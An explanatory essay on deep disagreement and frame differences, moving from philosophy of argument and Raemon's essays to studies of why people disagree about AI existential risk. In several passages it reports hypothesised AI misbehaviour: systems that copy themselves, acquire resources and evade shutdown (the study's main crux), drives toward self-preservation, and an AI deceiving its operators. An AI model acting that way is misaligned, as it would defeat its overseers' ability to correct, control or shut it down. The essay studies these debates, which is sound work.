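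A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, comes from a clash between framework propositions, the background commitments within which people argue. Two people may agree on all the history and statistics about affirmative action quotas and still disagree because one thinks only individuals have moral claims, while the other thinks groups have them too. Fogelin doesn't think bringing these commitments into the open will help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of acting. He thinks only persuasion is left in the end. He doesn't say such disagreements are common, and many of Raemon's examples wouldn't qualify. A boss and an employee who are covertly fighting over status may share nearly all their framework propositions.

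The philosopher Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), replied that people can and do reason about framework propositions. They can ask what would follow if groups had moral claims, or compare the idea with similar ones, and some change their minds as a result. He argued that if the evidence favours neither side, both should suspend judgment. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series and find that two equally good encyclopedias give different answers. Neither has a reason to prefer the one they happened to read first. Once both suspend judgment, they no longer disagree, although they still don't know who won. Feldman's claim is about what people should conclude, so it isn't refuted by people who stubbornly refuse to suspend judgment.

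Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds this too weak. Suppose A is certain of a statement h and B is certain that h is false. If both drop their beliefs, all that they still share about h is

h or not-h

which is true of any statement and tells them nothing. So consensus isn't enough for what Henderson calls a substantial resolution, which requires common ground on all the propositions that matter to the issue. An argument is productive if it adds to that common ground. This is the more useful standard when people have to act. A city council can't suspend judgment on the minimum wage for long, because leaving the wage alone is also a decision.

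Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two different models of deep disagreement in Fogelin's paper, apparently mixed by accident. Henderson reads Fogelin as making the practical point that argument gets harder as common ground shrinks and may at some stage become impossible in practice. On this reading, there may be ways forward. Henderson discusses a proposal by Dana Phillips that people who share few beliefs can still argue productively if they share a commitment to certain rules of argument, which is close to agreeing on what a conversation is for.

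Another option is to argue from premises that only the other person accepts, though Henderson notes that critics may call some of these techniques persuasion rather than argument. Trying on Habryka's outlook raises the same question, because imagining being someone else doesn't prove anything. Turner and Wright (2005), in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, separate the claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that they can't be resolved rationally at all. Raemon's method could be a rational way to resolve a dispute that argument can't, if a person who tries on another view then checks the facts it rests on.

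In a comment written after the frames essay, Raemon says that frames are somewhat arbitrary, but that there are still facts about whether a frame is consistent, whether it is self-defeating and whether it helps with a particular goal. For example, the ideal that everyone should pitch in is self-defeating if it leaves one person doing all the cleaning. Two people who share a goal can discuss these facts. This helps much less in Fogelin's hardest cases, where the goals are part of the disagreement. Raemon adds that people often build their identity around their frames, so telling someone that their frame is worse is often unproductive.

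### Pressing a frame on someone else

A person can also use frames to control somebody. Aella, a writer who grew up with an abusive father, described this in the essay "Frame Control". In the cases that worried Aella, people gradually come to see everything in another person's terms without noticing, until they doubt their own feelings and judgment. Aella argued that we should judge such behavior by its effect and ignore the intent, because the controller may sincerely mean well and the victim's sympathy helps the control continue.

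Raemon responded in March 2023 with *Tabooing "Frame Control"*, which tries to avoid the phrase because people use it inconsistently and can easily use it to attack others. Everyone has frames, and presenting one confidently is fine, though it may disorient a less assertive listener. Raemon distinguishes this from insisting on a frame after someone has objected, changing someone's frame by stealth, and threatening people who won't accept a frame. A mother-in-law who keeps asking about grandchildren, just after hearing that the couple are putting their careers first, is insistent but not very manipulative. A guru may do all of these things at once, and always choose what the argument is about, so that followers never get to discuss the questions that matter to them.

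Raemon thinks people don't need charisma to draw others into a distorted view. A depressed friend who constantly needs help can do it over several years. A boss with a strong vision can narrow how employees think, but the shared frame also helps them work together, and Raemon suggests that accepting a little of this narrowing may be part of what they get paid for. One commenter thought the discussion made ordinary people sound like helpless victims, and that the real wrong in the worst cases was intimidation. Raemon agreed that people should describe threats as threats.

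The more specific words are useful because they are easier to check. Others can observe whether a person kept insisting after an objection, but a charge that ignores intent is hard to disprove and easy to make against anyone with firm opinions. Trying on another person's outlook also calls for caution because it requires people to lower their guard, so it is better done with an equal like Habryka than with a guru.

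### Finding cruxes alone

In recent years Raemon has put more emphasis on what people can do alone. In a 5 February 2026 post on finding cruxes, Raemon says that double crux should not be the first step, because finding cruxes with somebody else is far more complicated than finding one's own, and the pair keep sliding back into ordinary debate. Starting with one's own plans is easier, since there is nobody to impress and a mistake has consequences.

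Raemon suggests thinking of at least three plans, including one quite different from the others, to avoid getting stuck in the initial frame. The next step is to ask what could make another plan better and express the answer as a number. For example, I might expect a project to take a month. I would drop it if it took a year, and probably if it took six months, but at three months my decision would depend on how good the alternative was. The crux is therefore whether the project will take more than about three months, and I can look for evidence on that.

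The post also has an older example involving Habryka. Raemon had argued that empathy makes people better at their jobs, and Habryka asked whether Elon Musk would be better at his job if he worked on becoming more empathetic. Raemon then had to imagine a particular person going to work the next day. Raemon might still have put the chance that it would help above 50%, but not as high as 90%.

An earlier post recommended recording such predictions on a website and checking them later. Raemon now thinks most of the short-term benefit comes from finding the crux, and that formal predictions can wait. The earlier post also shows how colleagues can have different cruxes about the same project. Before one of Raemon's workshops, a colleague made predictions about whether participants would use the techniques. Raemon expected a first attempt to have problems anyway, and mainly wanted to know whether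 the project's backers would think it worth paying for. Both questions were reasonable, but their answers would have changed different people's decisions.

None of this resolves a frame difference between two people, though someone who already knows their own cruxes should find it easier to explain what they are looking for. Raemon wrote in the earlier post that the prediction method felt promising but hadn't yet clearly proved useful, and that fewer than half of the techniques that had once felt promising had worked out.

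## Whether disputes about AI risk turn on frames

A dispute between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, helped to prompt *Noticing Frame Differences*. They disagreed about whether AI would make a sudden leap in ability, nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could quickly overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson expected slower gains spread across many organisations. As far as Raemon could tell, neither changed his mind much.

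Raemon reread parts of the debate and noticed three frame differences. One was in ontology. Hanson treats economics as the obvious way to look at AI, evolution and other large historical forces. Yudkowsky looks at the same history in terms of optimization and asks what happens when an optimizing process starts to improve itself. They also seemed to want different things from the conversation. Yudkowsky was trying to work out what to do about the far future, while Hanson was applying economics to a new subject to see whether anything interesting came of it.

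Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued in different styles. Yudkowsky liked to go through a case in order, settling each possible disagreement before moving on. He worried that people who start from the disagreement and work backwards will end up rationalizing. Hanson preferred to wait for the main point and challenge only what mattered to it, because most of what people say doesn't affect their main point. Raemon had seen both approaches go wrong and didn't know how to choose between them. Hanson's habit resembles looking for a crux, so the two differed partly over when to start looking for one. They discussed this difference openly, as Raemon recommends, but still didn't reach agreement.

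A better definition can help with part of the problem. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested judging the speed of an AI takeoff by its effect on the economy. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People who used "slow" and "fast" in different senses can each estimate the probability of that, whether they think in terms of markets or of optimization, though they may still base their estimates on very different models.

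Raemon's account of the debate is one reader's impression of two people. Three later studies looked at larger groups.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. In such a study, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

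The institute recruited eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "sceptics". The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, and two domain experts. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

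Participants argued on an online forum and met someone from the other group for a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Events outside the discussions caused part of this small change. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI as the reason.

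The participants had moderators, pay and plenty of time, so poor process does not easily explain their disagreement. Simple misunderstanding does not easily explain it either. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. If a frame difference kept them from agreeing, it did so even though both sides could describe the opposing view.

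The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four questions. The table shows four of the events they considered, with each group's median answers. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned / sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk if it doesn't (concerned / sceptics) |
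|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

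The best crux was the one about evaluators, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant they call Yael and a sceptic they call Blake. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the two participants' odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is then

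0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about 5% smaller than before. Most of the expected agreement comes from Yael worrying less if nothing turns up.

This looks like a failed search for a double crux, but arithmetic explains part of the failure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, so no question can be expected to move a sceptic far in percentage points. The change is larger in ratio terms. The concerned group's median estimate is now 250 times the sceptics' median, but it would be 25 times if evaluators found the abilities. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about 2100, and the researchers didn't ask how estimates would change if several cruxes came true together.

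Other results fit a frame difference better. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal crux, in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen. The real participants disagreed about that and also about what such growth would mean. The concerned group thought explosive growth 43% likely by 2070, and the sceptics 2%. If it did happen, the concerned group's median risk estimate would still be 26% and the sceptics' 0.5%.

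Each group also trusted its own experts. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the concerned group would learn most from whether alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics from whether superforecasters did. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity, since people may reasonably assume that someone whose thinking they trust has learned something important.

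Two people can also read the same crux differently. If both are asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a system that barely counts as resisting. One sceptic raised this objection to the evaluators question, saying the abilities might be present in a very weak form.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the thought that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. This group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. In Raemon's terms, the groups looked at different parts of history and used different standards of evidence.

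Yet the two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. This is a disagreement about a forecast, although nobody can check most of it soon.

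The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so it is too early to tell from them which group understood AI better. An earlier tournament, held by the institute in 2022, allows a first comparison. Superforecasters there expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. So neither the sceptics nor the experts can cite a better record on these questions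 as a reason to prefer their way of thinking.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar arguments

Perhaps many AI experts haven't encountered the arguments for taking the risk seriously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two thirds of them were academics, and the others included industry professionals and AI safety researchers.

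Field identified two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to say that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two clusters look like ontologies, since each begins with a view of what kind of thing AI is.

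But Field found the clusters by checking which answers went together, which doesn't show that people fall into two separate camps. Some of the answers would go together under almost any theory. For example, someone who thinks we can always switch AI off has an obvious reason to think the dangers are overstated. The groups also overlap, because 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said those risks were overstated.

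Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

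The contrast was stronger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. These figures still don't show whether reading about safety makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read about it.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, three about technological dangers and one ordinary news story about AI. None produced a clear change in opinion, but this was a weak test, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's study is a better test. Its sceptics read recommended material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts, but their median forecast still ended at 0.12%.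 Lack of exposure therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, though it may explain some scepticism among machine learning researchers.

The survey's response rate was about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work, so they may not represent safety researchers in general.

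### Where opposing arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for exactly where public arguments about AI diverge. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show with many guests from technology and science. Two language models split each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

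The models sorted premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. Finally, they picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Most of the paired speakers had never debated each other.

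On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs had conclusions that contradicted each other. Causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, and values also had a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. In the dispute over jobs, forecasts accounted for even more of the root disagreements, at 47.8%. Many of those were about whether AI will create new work, as earlier technologies did.

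The debate about AI companionship was different. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds companion chatbots, told Fridman that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman considers real human contact preferable. Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good people should want, not whether Kuyda's measurements are right. Across this debate, values accounted for 33.4% of disagreements, compared with 25.6% of premises. Definitions were also somewhat overrepresented, but the sample had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither difference was statistically significant. Causal disagreements were still the largest group, at 42.3%.

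Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments from 30 summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. The check did not cover how the models classified the speakers' disagreements. The speakers might also have resolved some differences if they had been able to talk to each other.

### Are causal disagreements factual?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that more evidence could narrow much of the dispute over existential risk, because researchers can investigate causal claims and forecasts. This may be too simple, as one of their own examples shows. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, compares AI safety to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of improvements. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, compares it to a perpetual motion machine.

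In the models' account, this clash of analogies comes from a forecast about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. But the analogies could equally produce the forecast. Someone who already thinks of AI as a jet engine will expect gradual improvement, and someone who thinks of it as an impossible machine will expect every safeguard to fail eventually. The causal claims would then still be about the world, but each man's frame would have led him to them.

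Koçak and colleagues' models also judged that speakers left 42.5% of value premises and 39.7% of definitions unstated, compared with about 5% of forecasts. An argument about predictions could therefore involve deeper differences that nobody states. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models fill in these missing premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants didn't discover a moral conflict either, despite months of contact. This is a good answer on values, since both groups in that study treated extinction as a terrible outcome and several sceptics thought even a 1% risk was far too high.

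The method works less well for frames in general. A language model can guess that a speaker values human contact, but Hanson's wish to explore an interesting question isn't a premise in any of his arguments, so the method wouldn't pick it up. The method also has no separate category for disputes over what counts as evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, and so amount to religious speculation, not science. Yudkowsky's argument on the same podcast is about the moment when an AI becomes able to deceive the people running it. Andreessen rejects this kind of reasoning altogether, so adding steps to it is unlikely to persuade him.

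If the dispute over existential risk is mainly factual, people who come to agree about how AI will develop should then come to agree about the danger, and good evidence should move both sides in ways they would have accepted beforehand. If it comes mainly from different frames, the two sides should interpret the same event differently, and both should fit surprises into the models they already have. Sceptics should also distrust long theoretical arguments about subjects unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists whether they do as a question for future research.

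The results so far are mixed. The two groups give similar odds that AI will outperform people at most mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk by that date differ more than a hundredfold. This gives some support to the idea that the dispute turns on frames, but the groups also disagree about other forecasts that matter, such as how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. The sceptics distrust theory, but by their own account a demonstration that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown would raise their median estimate of the risk tenfold, so people can prefer different kinds of evidence and still accept some of the same evidence.

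The evaluators' crux could help to separate the two explanations by the end of 2030, but it would be a good test only if evaluators find the abilities they are looking for. In that case, the sceptics' median should rise from about 0.1% to 1%, which would suggest that they had been waiting for evidence, as they said. If they instead decided that the abilities were too weak to count, that would look more like a difference in frame, unless the abilities really were weak. If evaluators find nothing, the concerned group's median should fall by only a couple of percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift among eleven people.
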